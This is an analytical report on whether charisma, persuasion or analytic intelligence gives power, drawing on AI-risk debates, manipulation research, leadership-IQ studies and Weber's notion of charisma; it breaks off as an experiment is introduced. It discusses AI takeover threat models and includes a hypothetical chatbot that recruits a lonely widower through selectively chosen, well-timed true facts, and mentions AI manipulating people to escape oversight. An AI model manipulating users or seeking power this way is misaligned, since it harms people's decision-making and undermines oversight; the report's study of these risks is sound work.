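# Charisma, persuasion and intelligence as routes to power, and which of them makes advanced AI more dangerous

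## What is being compared: intelligence, charisma, persuasion and power

People commonly cite charisma, persuasiveness and intelligence to explain how some individuals gain power over others. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) debate how these abilities relate and which of them would let an AI system gain power over people and institutions. If power comes mostly from reasoning and technical skill, the systems to watch are those that outperform scientists and programmers, but if it comes mostly from winning people over, a system with ordinary technical skill and exceptional persuasiveness could be more dangerous. Participants in the debate often disagree before they consider any evidence because they use "intelligence" to mean different things.

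### The dispute over the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. Some readers object that they overrate intelligence, because charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars do better in the world than clever people with poor social skills. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, a page on the book's website, with an argument that Yudkowsky has made since 2007. It has four steps:

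1. Many of the most successful humans owe their success to charisma more than to book learning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this.
2. Charisma comes from processes in the brain, some of them unconscious, just as skill in engineering does.
3. "Intelligence", as they use the word, means whatever separates human brains from mouse brains, and both charisma and engineering skill belong to that difference.
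4. The success of charismatic people is therefore no evidence against the importance of intelligence, and an artificial intelligence in the full sense would have charisma too.

Step 2 is true but gives the conclusion little support, because the brain also produces sleep, hunger and panic, which nobody counts as intelligence. The argument depends on step 3, which is a decision about how to use a word. That decision is defensible. Humans can move a crowd to tears and walk on the moon, mice can do neither, and someone who wants a single name for the whole difference may reasonably choose "intelligence".

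The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay from May of that year, starts from a definition in terms of goals, which he had offered in conversation and which his questioner then turned against him. His argument is longer:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. Then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin lead among the living.
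3. People who talk about superintelligent AI do not have an enhanced Trump in mind, so this definition has turned "intelligence" into another word for power.
4. Suppose instead that intelligence is skill with abstract concepts. The most powerful people do not have the most of it.
5. What they have is authority, and the trust that gets large numbers of people to work with them.
6. Developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and skill of that kind has no strong correlation with power.
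7. AI systems can therefore become much smarter, in the way they are now doing, without becoming more powerful to the same degree.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height. He gives no figures, and whether step 4 holds depends on data on the measured ability of leaders.

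The two arguments directly conflict on very little. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares need for their point about where charisma comes from. They also grant that the nerds do not run the world. Patel's steps 5 and 6 concern which abilities today's training builds and how much of a ruler's power lies in his abilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares's page discusses neither question. One can accept that charisma is a product of the brain and still not know whether training an AI to be a superb programmer would also make it a superb politician.

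The two sides also compare minds across different gaps in ability. Most mental abilities rise together from mouse to human, but they vary much more independently among humans. A gifted physicist, for example, may be bad at persuading a political party meeting. Which comparison suits AI depends on how far above human ability a system gets and how evenly its abilities grow.

Patel's Stalin example exposes a weakness in loose versions of the goal-based definition of intelligence, but a more careful version avoids it. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed many published definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as a property of the individual agent, so Stalin's secret police and party apparatus don't count as part of his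 intelligence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they add that the agent must cope with a range of possibilities it could not fully anticipate.

Stalin succeeded in one environment. When a dictator orders engineers to build dams and physicists to build bombs, he uses their abilities to reach goals in many fields, which is why the example seems to fit the definition. Judging Stalin's own intelligence by Legg and Hutter's standard would require removing him from office and placing him in a series of unfamiliar settings, such as a shipping firm, a laboratory and a village where nobody had heard of him. An informal definition that appears in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) similarly limits intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world."

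With this repair, the definition of intelligence leaves out offices and armies, so it no longer implies anything about how much power an intelligent agent will get. Anyone who wants to argue from intelligence to power now needs evidence, which is roughly what Patel wants.

In their fuller account, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering through it towards some outcome. Minds that predict very well tend to make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to predict, whereas minds that steer very well may pursue quite different outcomes. Steering includes steering a crowd or a committee, so social skill is also part of intelligence by this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say whether a system that is very good at steering a software project will also be able to steer a parliament.

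One reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the human division of labour between physicists and politicians need not apply to machines. With the right training data, the reader argued, an AI could in principle combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with Trump's intuitive feel for people, and thousands of its copies could then cooperate. This seems possible, though as the reader acknowledged, it depends on the data. Choosing a definition settles what to call this combination of abilities, but not whether an AI would acquire them together, in sequence or not at all.

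### Abilities, power and authority

People use "intelligence" in both senses, so this report names them separately. Analytic intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve abstract problems. It is what people usually mean by "raw intelligence", and roughly what IQ tests measure. Intelligence in the wide sense is every mental ability that lets an agent reach its goals, including social skill. Yudkowsky and Soares's "whole package" is intelligence in the wide sense, while Patel's physicists excel in analytic intelligence. For AI systems, the nearest counterpart to analytic intelligence is technical ability, meaning skill at science, mathematics, programming and computer security.

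Charisma is the capacity to win attention, trust and devotion through one's manner, words and signals. Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. A dull accountant can use a good spreadsheet to persuade a board to close a factory, and a charismatic singer can have millions of devoted followers without ever trying to persuade them of anything. Charisma also depends on a person's face and voice as well as their brain. An AI system doesn't naturally have a face or voice, but developers can give it synthetic ones.

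Power is the ability to get large numbers of people or resources to serve one's ends. Authority is power that comes from an office or role that others accept as legitimate. A finance minister can move billions with a signature, but she loses that ability when she leaves office, even though her mind is the same. Patel makes this point about Trump, whose power he traces to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. A candidate may need great persuasive skill to win an election, but once she is in office, officials will carry out her instructions without having to be persuaded each time.

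These distinctions matter for AI because the definitions of intelligence above describe an agent, while power is partly a relation between an agent and everyone else. A developer can train a model to reason better or write more persuasively, but training alone cannot make a population regard the model as its lawful government. A persuasive model might try to win that recognition, and people might also give it authority for reasons unrelated to its charm, such as its record of managing a power grid.

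### Persuasion and manipulation

Not all persuasion is objectionable, so researchers who want to measure the harmful kind need a way to distinguish it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives an account of the difference that some later experiments build on. It deals mainly with language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then adapt to answer questions and hold conversations.

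El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that the target cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the target could, at least in theory, resist. It can be rational or manipulative, and they define both forms by the AI system's outputs, which must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A rationally persuasive output does this by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it must also be likely to damage the autonomy or quality of the person's decision-making.

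On this account, deception is manipulation in which the persuader instils false beliefs. Manipulation does not always involve deception. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan may not give her any false beliefs.

The definition of a manipulative output does not refer to what the system wants or intends, so nobody has to settle whether a language model has intentions before classifying what it wrote. Some categories overlap, though. El-Sayed and colleagues count threatening language as a form of coercion and also list threats among the strategies of manipulation.

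El-Sayed and colleagues also rank the mechanisms of AI persuasion by how harmful each is in itself. They rank deception and strategies such as gaslighting and fearmongering as the most harmful. In the middle are building trust and rapport, displaying human-like traits, and changing how a choice appears, for example through selective information. Personalisation, or fitting a message to its recipient, ranks as the least harmful. For example, telling a hurried traveller that the train is faster than the car, and an environmentalist that it pollutes less, gives each a reason relevant to what they care about. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that the ranking is inexact and that personalisation can make the more harmful mechanisms more effective.

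Much of what people call charisma would fall under trust and rapport, which in their list includes politeness, flattery, mirroring and appeals to shared interests. That category's middle position in the ranking seems fair, because people listen more readily to someone they like, and this helps an honest adviser as much as a swindler.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary examples. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone tricks nobody, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Graphic photographs on cigarette packets work on the feelings even of smokers who already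 know the facts, but few people would call the health ministry manipulative for using them. Noggle also describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that influences only resemble the clear cases more or less closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice.

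For studying power, manipulation can be defined broadly as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example through deception or pressure. This covers both lying and nagging. The definition doesn't explain what the two have in common, but this flaw matters less in a working definition than it would in a philosophical theory.

El-Sayed and colleagues explain why the manner of persuasion can matter even when the result is the same. They distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide, from outcome harm, which results from the decision. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still end badly, as when someone follows sound dietary advice and develops an eating disorder. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful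 Manipulation*, applied this distinction in experiments at Google DeepMind. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm and recorded changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so neither measure can replace the other.

### A hard case: true arguments for a lonely man

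The definitions work well for liars and honest advisers, but less well for someone who says only true things and chooses each one for its effect.

Suppose a widower lives alone and talks to a chatbot most evenings. The company that runs the chatbot has told it to recruit members for a political movement. The chatbot truthfully tells him that the local branch meets on Thursdays within walking distance of his house, that most members are about his age, and that last month they cooked for a member who was in hospital. It chose these facts because he had mentioned how quiet the house is, and it raises them late at night, when he feels the quiet most.

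The chatbot seems to meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. Company is a good reason for a lonely man to join a movement, and fitting the reasons to the man is personalisation, which they rank lowest for risk. The chatbot no longer meets the definition if it leaves out that the movement expects a tenth of each member's income, or says nothing about the movement's politics. This is cherry-picking, which they list among the ways of altering how a choice appears, and it can mislead a person without any false statements.

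The chatbot could instead answer every question fully and volunteer the cost and the politics, while still choosing its moments and arguments by what works on him. The philosopher Moti Gorin would still see room for manipulation. His paper *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) argues against the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, and several of its cases involve only reasoning. In one, Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects, accepts the arguments and kills himself. In another, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time and first gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. He then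 has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later found his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, although every argument he gave you was good.

On Gorin's account, a manipulator cares whether a reason will work, not whether it justifies anything. Good reasons often work, so manipulators use them. In the widower's case, this makes the company's attitude decisive. If the company would have been just as willing to have the chatbot use falsehoods if they had worked better, the true arguments were also manipulative.

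One objection is that a salesman who would lie if he had to, but who has an excellent product, perhaps has a bad character but has not harmed his customers. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would support this objection, since it is based on the effect on the person's decision-making, not the persuader's motives. The widower's case then depends on whether the late-night timing made him put companionship above things he would care about in the morning. If it did, the chatbot exploited his judgement, even though its statements were true. If he would have made the same decision over breakfast with all the facts, "manipulation" seems too strong a word, whatever one thinks of the company.

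Either way, a reader who had only the chatbot's messages could not be certain of the answer, because it depends on what the chatbot left out, on the man's state of mind and, if Gorin is right, on what the company would have been willing to do. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves say the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Akbulut and colleagues cautiously named their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy", because a participant may have responded to honest arguments, to manipulative cues or to some of each.

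Uncertainty about how much of persuasion is manipulative matters a great deal for judging whether someone was wronged, but less for judging how much influence the persuader gained. A persuader who uses only true arguments can still get a man to give away his savings, his vote or his employer's passwords.

### Three questions that people run together

The popular debate is about whether charisma or intelligence is more dangerous in an AI. This involves at least three questions, which need different evidence.

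One question is which ability gives people power. Historians and psychologists can study this without reference to computers, by comparing leaders with other people and asking what an office or a crisis contributed to their success. The answer may differ between individuals and groups, because a person's ability can make others powerful without making that person powerful. Patel points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

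Another question is which ability AI acquires first. To answer it, researchers have to test AI systems directly, usually in experiments with a control group, whose participants don't receive the treatment being tested and so show what would have happened without it. In Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, people rated their belief on a topic from 0 to 100 and then learned more about it. Some chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, while the control group turned over cards with fixed information. Both the cards and the model favoured one side, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to slanted information. Using a control group that read nothing on the topic would have measured the combined effect of the information and the conversation, and would probably have made the model look more persuasive.

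Researchers usually report the results of such experiments with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated at the common 95 per cent level would contain the true value. An average shift of 10 points is good evidence of an effect if the interval runs from 8 to 12, but an interval from −3 to 23 includes zero, so that result is compatible with no effect.

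The last question is which ability does more damage once an AI has it. The answer depends partly on whether a criminal or a government is directing the AI, or whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both malicious actors who use AI to talk people into harmful decisions and AI systems that manipulate people to escape oversight. The ability that brings the most power is not necessarily the one that does the most damage. Designing a dangerous virus, for example, requires no followers, but it does require technical skill that a demagogue with millions of followers may lack.

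An answer to one of these questions therefore doesn't automatically answer another. Patel moves from the first question to the second when he infers that, because physicists do not rule, AI trained on technical work will not gain power in step with its skill. The inference may be sound, but it needs the extra premise that AI would have to gain power the way humans do. An AI system might make a thousand copies of itself and hold a million conversations at once, which no human physicist can do. Patel's own view is that such systems would come out on top through automated firms that outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition doesn't directly answer any of the three questions. Under it, a complete artificial mind would include charisma, but it leaves open whether charisma would come early or late and how much harm it would do on arrival.

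## Whether powerful people are unusually intelligent

Patel's case against equating intelligence with power depends on a factual claim, that the most powerful people do not have the most analytic intelligence. Researchers have collected evidence on this for decades, mostly by comparing leaders' scores on written tests with other people's. An argument about AI that starts from such evidence goes roughly like this:

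1. If analytic intelligence were the main source of power, the most powerful people would come from its extreme top.
2. They do not.
3. Analytic intelligence is therefore not the main source of power.
4. An AI system with far more analytic intelligence than any human would therefore not gain power to match.

### Barak and Edelman's version

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman gave a detailed version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI systems will outperform humans in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a system that plans over years. But they doubt that such a system would beat humans who have powerful AI tools of their own.

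Barak and Edelman argue that extra reasoning ability helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, because the plan's success depends more on events that no one can foresee. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its lead shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They think companies and countries behave in much the same way. On this view, an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive, and a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with one run entirely by AI.

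Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from human leaders. They grant that intelligence is more than IQ, but they expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing large amounts of information quickly, an ability that IQ scores approximate in humans. If that ability were key to leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, which means an IQ of about 145 or higher on the usual scale.

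They then look at Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. Their conversions imply a scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which the last column below uses to convert the scores into IQ points.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) | Approximate IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 | 106 |
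| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 | 109 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 | 109 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 | 111 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 | 113 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 | 114 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 | 115 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 | 118 |

No group averages close to 145. The politicians and chief executives score lower than the doctors, but all earn more. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with long horizons demand less cognitive skill than jobs such as medicine, law and engineering.

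Another plausible explanation for that difference is that medical schools choose students largely by academic results, which have a lot in common with cognitive tests, while voters and company boards choose people for many other reasons. The scores may therefore reflect how people get into an occupation more than what helps them once they are there. Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, but find this implausible because companies pay chief executives so much that they have every reason to choose well. That is a fair argument for large companies but a less convincing one for parliaments, since voters don't choose representatives the way investors choose managers.

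A mathematically minded reader of the essay also objected to how it sorts occupations. Some mathematicians follow a research programme for many years before anyone knows whether it will work, while many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. If the reader is right, the table matches the length of people's planning horizons less closely than Barak and Edelman suggest.

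The three rows for chief executives also complicate that interpretation. The average score rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, where chief executives direct far more people and money. Within business, cognitive ability and power therefore rise together, although the whole difference is less than half a standard deviation.

### What studies of leaders have found

The broadest evidence comes from *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), a meta-analysis that statistically combined many earlier studies, covering 151 independent samples from 96 sources. It found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Range restriction occurs when a study includes only people who have already been selected, such as managers at a demanding firm. Their intelligence scores vary less than those of the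 general population, which makes any correlation with leadership look weaker than it is.

"Leadership" here means becoming a leader in a group or being effective as one. This is related to power but not the same, since a well-regarded supervisor of twelve people counts as a successful leader. The studies also did little to measure social skill. Nearly 95 per cent of them used written intelligence tests, according to a University of Florida news item about the research, *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). The result therefore concerns analytic intelligence and does not show how much intelligence in the wider sense contributes. In the same news item, Judge pointed to personality, saying that Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan were both charismatic partly because both were extroverts.

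The few studies that asked people how intelligent a leader seemed found stronger correlations between intelligence and leadership than those that used written tests. Observers may notice abilities that the tests don't measure. Or they may assume that a successful leader must be clever, or mistake confidence and fluency for intelligence.

The best-known contrary testimony has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky has written that he grew up thinking executives rose through charisma and flattery, and that meeting some of them changed his mind. At a conference, he had planned to criticise a speaker's analogy between biological immune systems and defences against dangerous nanotechnology. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson was ahead of him in the queue and criticised it more thoroughly than he would have, using details about how viruses evolve. At a later gathering, where about half the guests were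 chief executives, Yudkowsky found them "visibly much smarter than average mortals". He thought they understood difficult topics faster, made fewer mistakes and were readier to take up other people's suggestions.

This evidence is anecdotal, and Yudkowsky warns that his sample is extremely biased because he met only executives who attend the kind of events he is invited to. The few members of Congress he had met seemed to him less sharp than the hedge-fund managers. Several readers added that he was judging people by how impressive they seemed in conversation, and that seeming impressive is a large part of a chief executive's job. His impression is still compatible with the test scores, since a roomful of people with an average IQ of 115 would seem noticeably quicker than a random crowd, and technology investors may well score higher than that.

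### Whether a leader can be too intelligent

A single correlation would be misleading if intelligence helped leaders only up to a point. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of this kind in 1985. He and two colleagues later tested it on managers in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017).

A leader who is *x* standard deviations above a group's average intelligence scores higher than a share Φ(*x*) of the group, assuming intelligence in the group follows a bell curve. If people follow whoever solves problems best, Φ(*x*) measures the leader's influence. More intelligence then always helps, but by less and less. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises the share from 50 to 84 per cent, and the next standard deviation raises it only to 98 per cent.

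Simonton then adds two complications. Members who score more than about one standard deviation below the leader cannot follow what the leader is saying, so only Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) of the group both looks up to the leader and understands. Members who score above the leader, a share of 1 − Φ(*x*), may criticise and compete. Subtracting the critics from the followers gives

influence = Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) − [1 − Φ(*x*)].

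This is largest at *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. For office staff with an average IQ of 106, the ideal leader would have an IQ of about 124.

To test this, Antonakis and his co-authors studied 379 mid-level managers from 30 countries, most of them at seven multinational companies. An average of nearly eight subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated each manager's leadership. The researchers had complete data, including a 12-minute intelligence test, for 171 of the managers, whose average IQ was about 111. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then began to fall. This pattern appeared for eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders. The researchers had also predicted the reverse for the styles that people associate with bad leaders, but did not find it.

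The evidence that ratings rise with IQ is stronger than the evidence that they fall at very high IQs. The average and spread of the scores suggest that only about ten of the 171 managers had an IQ above 130. The researchers also fitted a quadratic curve, which cannot level off and must eventually turn down once it bends. Their checks for unusual observations did not change the result, but with so few very high scorers, it is hard to rule out that ratings stop rising without falling.

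Personality seems to have mattered more than intelligence for these ratings. Age, sex, personality and intelligence together accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation. The straight-line effect of intelligence added only about half a percentage point to what the other traits explained, and allowing for the curve in the relationship added just over three more. Agreeableness predicted the ratings strongly, which surprised the researchers, while conscientiousness predicted them only weakly. Managers described their own personalities in a questionnaire, so even this study did not test social skill directly.

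Antonakis and colleagues stress that they measured how people saw the managers, not what the managers achieved, and the two can differ a great deal. They cite Simonton's research on United States presidents, in which estimates of intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, but the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. The presidents never took IQ tests, and there have been only a few dozen of them, so neither result deserves much weight on its own. They do suggest that intelligence may help people use power well more than it helps them win elections. Businesses may select leaders differently from voters, since Antonakis and colleagues also cite research by Wai and Rindermann which found that people in the top 1 per cent of intelligence were disproportionately common among the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest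 in the United States.

### How intelligent should one expect leaders to be?

Barak and Edelman expect that, if intelligence is key to leadership, leaders will come from the most intelligent 0.1 per cent of people. A simple calculation shows that this is a demanding expectation.

If intelligence and attained power each follow a bell curve and have a linear relation with a correlation of 0.27, a person's expected intelligence, in standard deviations above the average, is 0.27 times their power on the same scale. The 0.27 is the corrected figure from Judge and colleagues for leadership, not power, so this calculation is an illustration and not an estimate. Someone with more power than all but one person in a million is 4.75 standard deviations above the average in power, so their expected intelligence is 0.27 × 4.75 = 1.28 standard deviations above the average, an IQ of about 119.

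Roughly one person in ten has an IQ above 119. Individual leaders would vary widely around this figure. About one in eleven would be less intelligent than the average person, while about 3 per cent would be in the top 0.1 per cent, some thirty times the share in the general population. Intelligence could therefore give people a real advantage in gaining power even if most leaders don't seem brilliant.

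Conversely, people who are one in a million in intelligence would average 1.28 standard deviations above the mean in power. That is only around the top tenth, so one shouldn't expect most of them to hold leadership positions.

The average one-in-a-million leader would be as intelligent as Barak and Edelman's premise requires only if the correlation between power and intelligence were about 0.65, and less exclusive positions would require a higher correlation. About one Swedish adult in 20,000 is a member of parliament. If the members were exactly the most powerful people in Sweden, they would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average in power. Their average cognitive score is 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, which would then imply a correlation of about 0.18. The true correlation is probably higher, because many of the most powerful Swedes run companies and do not sit in parliament.

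Leaders' moderate scores also follow from selection on several traits at once. A party may want a candidate with charm, stamina, loyalty and a quick mind, and the candidate will also need luck. Very few people are extreme in all of these, so most of the cleverest people drop out because they lack something else. A party could always prefer the cleverer of two otherwise equal candidates and still end up with leaders of moderate intelligence.

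None of this shows that analytic intelligence is the main source of power among humans. With a correlation of 0.27, intelligence would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in power (0.27 squared). Step 3 of the argument therefore seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than that intelligence hardly matters.

### From human leaders to AI

Drawing conclusions about AI from human leaders is harder to defend, because a correlation depends on how much people differ in a trait as well as on how useful the trait is. Almost every candidate for high office can read a briefing and follow an argument, so these abilities do little to explain who wins, although nobody could do the job without them. When a task requires a minimum level of an ability, studies that include only people above that level will understate how much the ability matters.

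If each standard deviation of intelligence added 0.27 standard deviations of power, as in the worked example, a mind with average luck, charm and connections would need to be 17.6 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence to match the power of a one-in-a-million leader. The most intelligent person alive is probably a little over six standard deviations above average, if the bell curve holds that far out. We can't learn from studies of humans whether the relationship stays linear up to 17.6, flattens or becomes steeper. The scale also loses its meaning there, because a standard deviation describes how humans differ from each other.

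Katja Grace, who studies the arguments about AI risk, disputes the common reply that humans are too similar for evidence about leaders to reveal much. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that the gap between mediocre and top human performance is often large compared with the whole range below mediocre. Her example is chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage in Elo rating can expect about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points and cites rough guesses of 400 to 2,800 points for the gap between amateur and random play. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not play at world-champion level until 1997.

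This is good evidence that the human range in chess isn't narrow. It is weaker evidence about power, because chess ratings measure a skill that people practise for years rather than general intelligence. Chess programs also kept improving after they passed the best humans, so the example gives no reason to think that human champions are near the limit of what is possible.

Grace argues more generally that intelligence competes with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness, and she knows of no reason why it should eventually outweigh them all. She cites very rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a helpful but not overwhelming advantage. She also notes that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. An AI system might start with few of the other advantages, since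 it might have no legal right to own property or vote, and people might distrust it.

She also questions whether individual intelligence explains human power at all. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person in a rich country today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from earlier generations' knowledge and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Barak and Edelman argue similarly that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was smarter. Ability can make a society powerful without doing much for the individuals who have it, as in Patel's example of Trevithick and Britain.

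Grace estimates that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and she argues that a single AI system somewhat more capable than a human shouldn't be able to repeat such a feat alone. But she also thinks AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other. A large population of such systems would be more like a society than a lone genius, so studies of individual leaders would be a poor guide to its power.

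People who expect power to keep growing steeply with intelligence have as much to prove as people who expect it to level off, because the human data don't favor either view. Barak and Edelman at least offer a reason it might level off, which is that large social systems are unpredictable. Grace similarly asks how much better than humans anyone could possibly do a given task. No machine can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, and better thinking may not extend a weather forecast very far.

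However, seeking power doesn't always require long forecasts. A sailor can cross an ocean by responding well to changes in the wind, without predicting them for the whole voyage. Contests between rivals may also leave plenty of room for useful improvement. As Grace says, winning a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so further improvement can still help after both sides have become very good.

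Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that superior intelligence would make an AI good at manipulating people. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. But people do get bones away from dogs, often by offering something tastier, and they are probably better at it than other dogs are. An intelligence advantage therefore seems to help, although it doesn't guarantee success.

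Another reader of their essay objected that an AI might need better long-term strategies in only one field, if they gave it a decisive advantage there. This is a reasonable objection to the essay's confident title. The dispute then becomes whether such a field exists and whether success in it would bring control over anything else. Machines have had a decisive advantage in chess for decades without gaining any power over the players they beat.

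## What charisma achieves, and what office and circumstance achieve

If test scores explain only a small part of who gains power, charisma might explain some of the rest. This is difficult to test, because people tend to call leaders charismatic after those leaders have succeeded. Journalists may call a chief executive magnetic when her company triples its profits, but they might have found the same speeches long-winded if the company had gone bankrupt. Testing whether charisma helps people gain power therefore requires measuring it independently of the leader's success.

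### Recognition and technique

The German sociologist Max Weber brought the word "charisma", from the Greek for "gift", into the study of politics in the early twentieth century. He distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command them. They may follow custom, as with a hereditary chief, they may follow rules that give powers to an office, as with a tax inspector, or they may believe that the leader is personally extraordinary. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d’Adda and colleagues, 2021) quotes Weber's description of charismatic leaders as appearing to have "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities".

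For Weber, charismatic authority, the third kind, depends on followers' recognition. A prophet whom nobody believes has no such authority, however striking he is, and a leader who keeps failing his followers will lose it. It is also hard to pass on, so to outlive its founder, a movement usually has to replace devotion to him with customs or offices.

Some leaders do have the kind of authority Weber describes. In 1924, when Adolf Hitler was in prison for a failed coup, he ordered his banned and disintegrating party to stop planning armed revolt and start contesting elections. He held no public office and could not have punished anyone who ignored him. But Weber's account doesn't explain why people follow such a leader. If having charisma means being recognised as extraordinary, then it is nearly circular to say that a leader won followers through charisma.

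Antonakis and his co-authors avoid this circularity by defining charisma through what the leader does. They describe it as the ability to convey information in a symbolic, emotional way that appeals to values. Most earlier researchers had asked followers to rate their leaders in questionnaires, but Antonakis's team objects that such ratings also reflect other things, such as the situation the leader and follower are in. His team instead counts specific signals: nine verbal tactics, along with gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

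Charismatic verbal tactics are supposed to make a message easier to picture and remember, and to stir emotion. Suppose a hospital manager wants nurses to wash their hands more often. She could say that washing reduces infections, which is true but easy to forget. Or she could use a contrast ("We do this for the patients, not for the inspectors"), a rhetorical question ("Would you want a nurse to skip it before touching your own child?") or a three-part list ("Before the bed, after the bed, every bed"). The other verbal tactics are using metaphors, telling stories, showing moral conviction, putting the group's feelings into words, setting ambitious goals and expressing confidence that people can reach them.

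A researcher can count these tactics in a transcript without knowing whether the speaker succeeded. Speakers can also add them deliberately, so at least part of charisma is a technique that people can learn. Counting tactics leaves out much of what Weber meant by charisma, such as a reputation for miracles or victories, but it makes experiments possible.

### What a charismatic speech adds

In November 2013, Birmingham Children's Hospital needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. Antonakis and colleagues hired temporary workers through an employment agency to do this at home. The workers did not know they were taking part in a study. They came to the agency in small groups to learn the task and collect their materials, and then heard a five-minute motivational speech from a professional actor.

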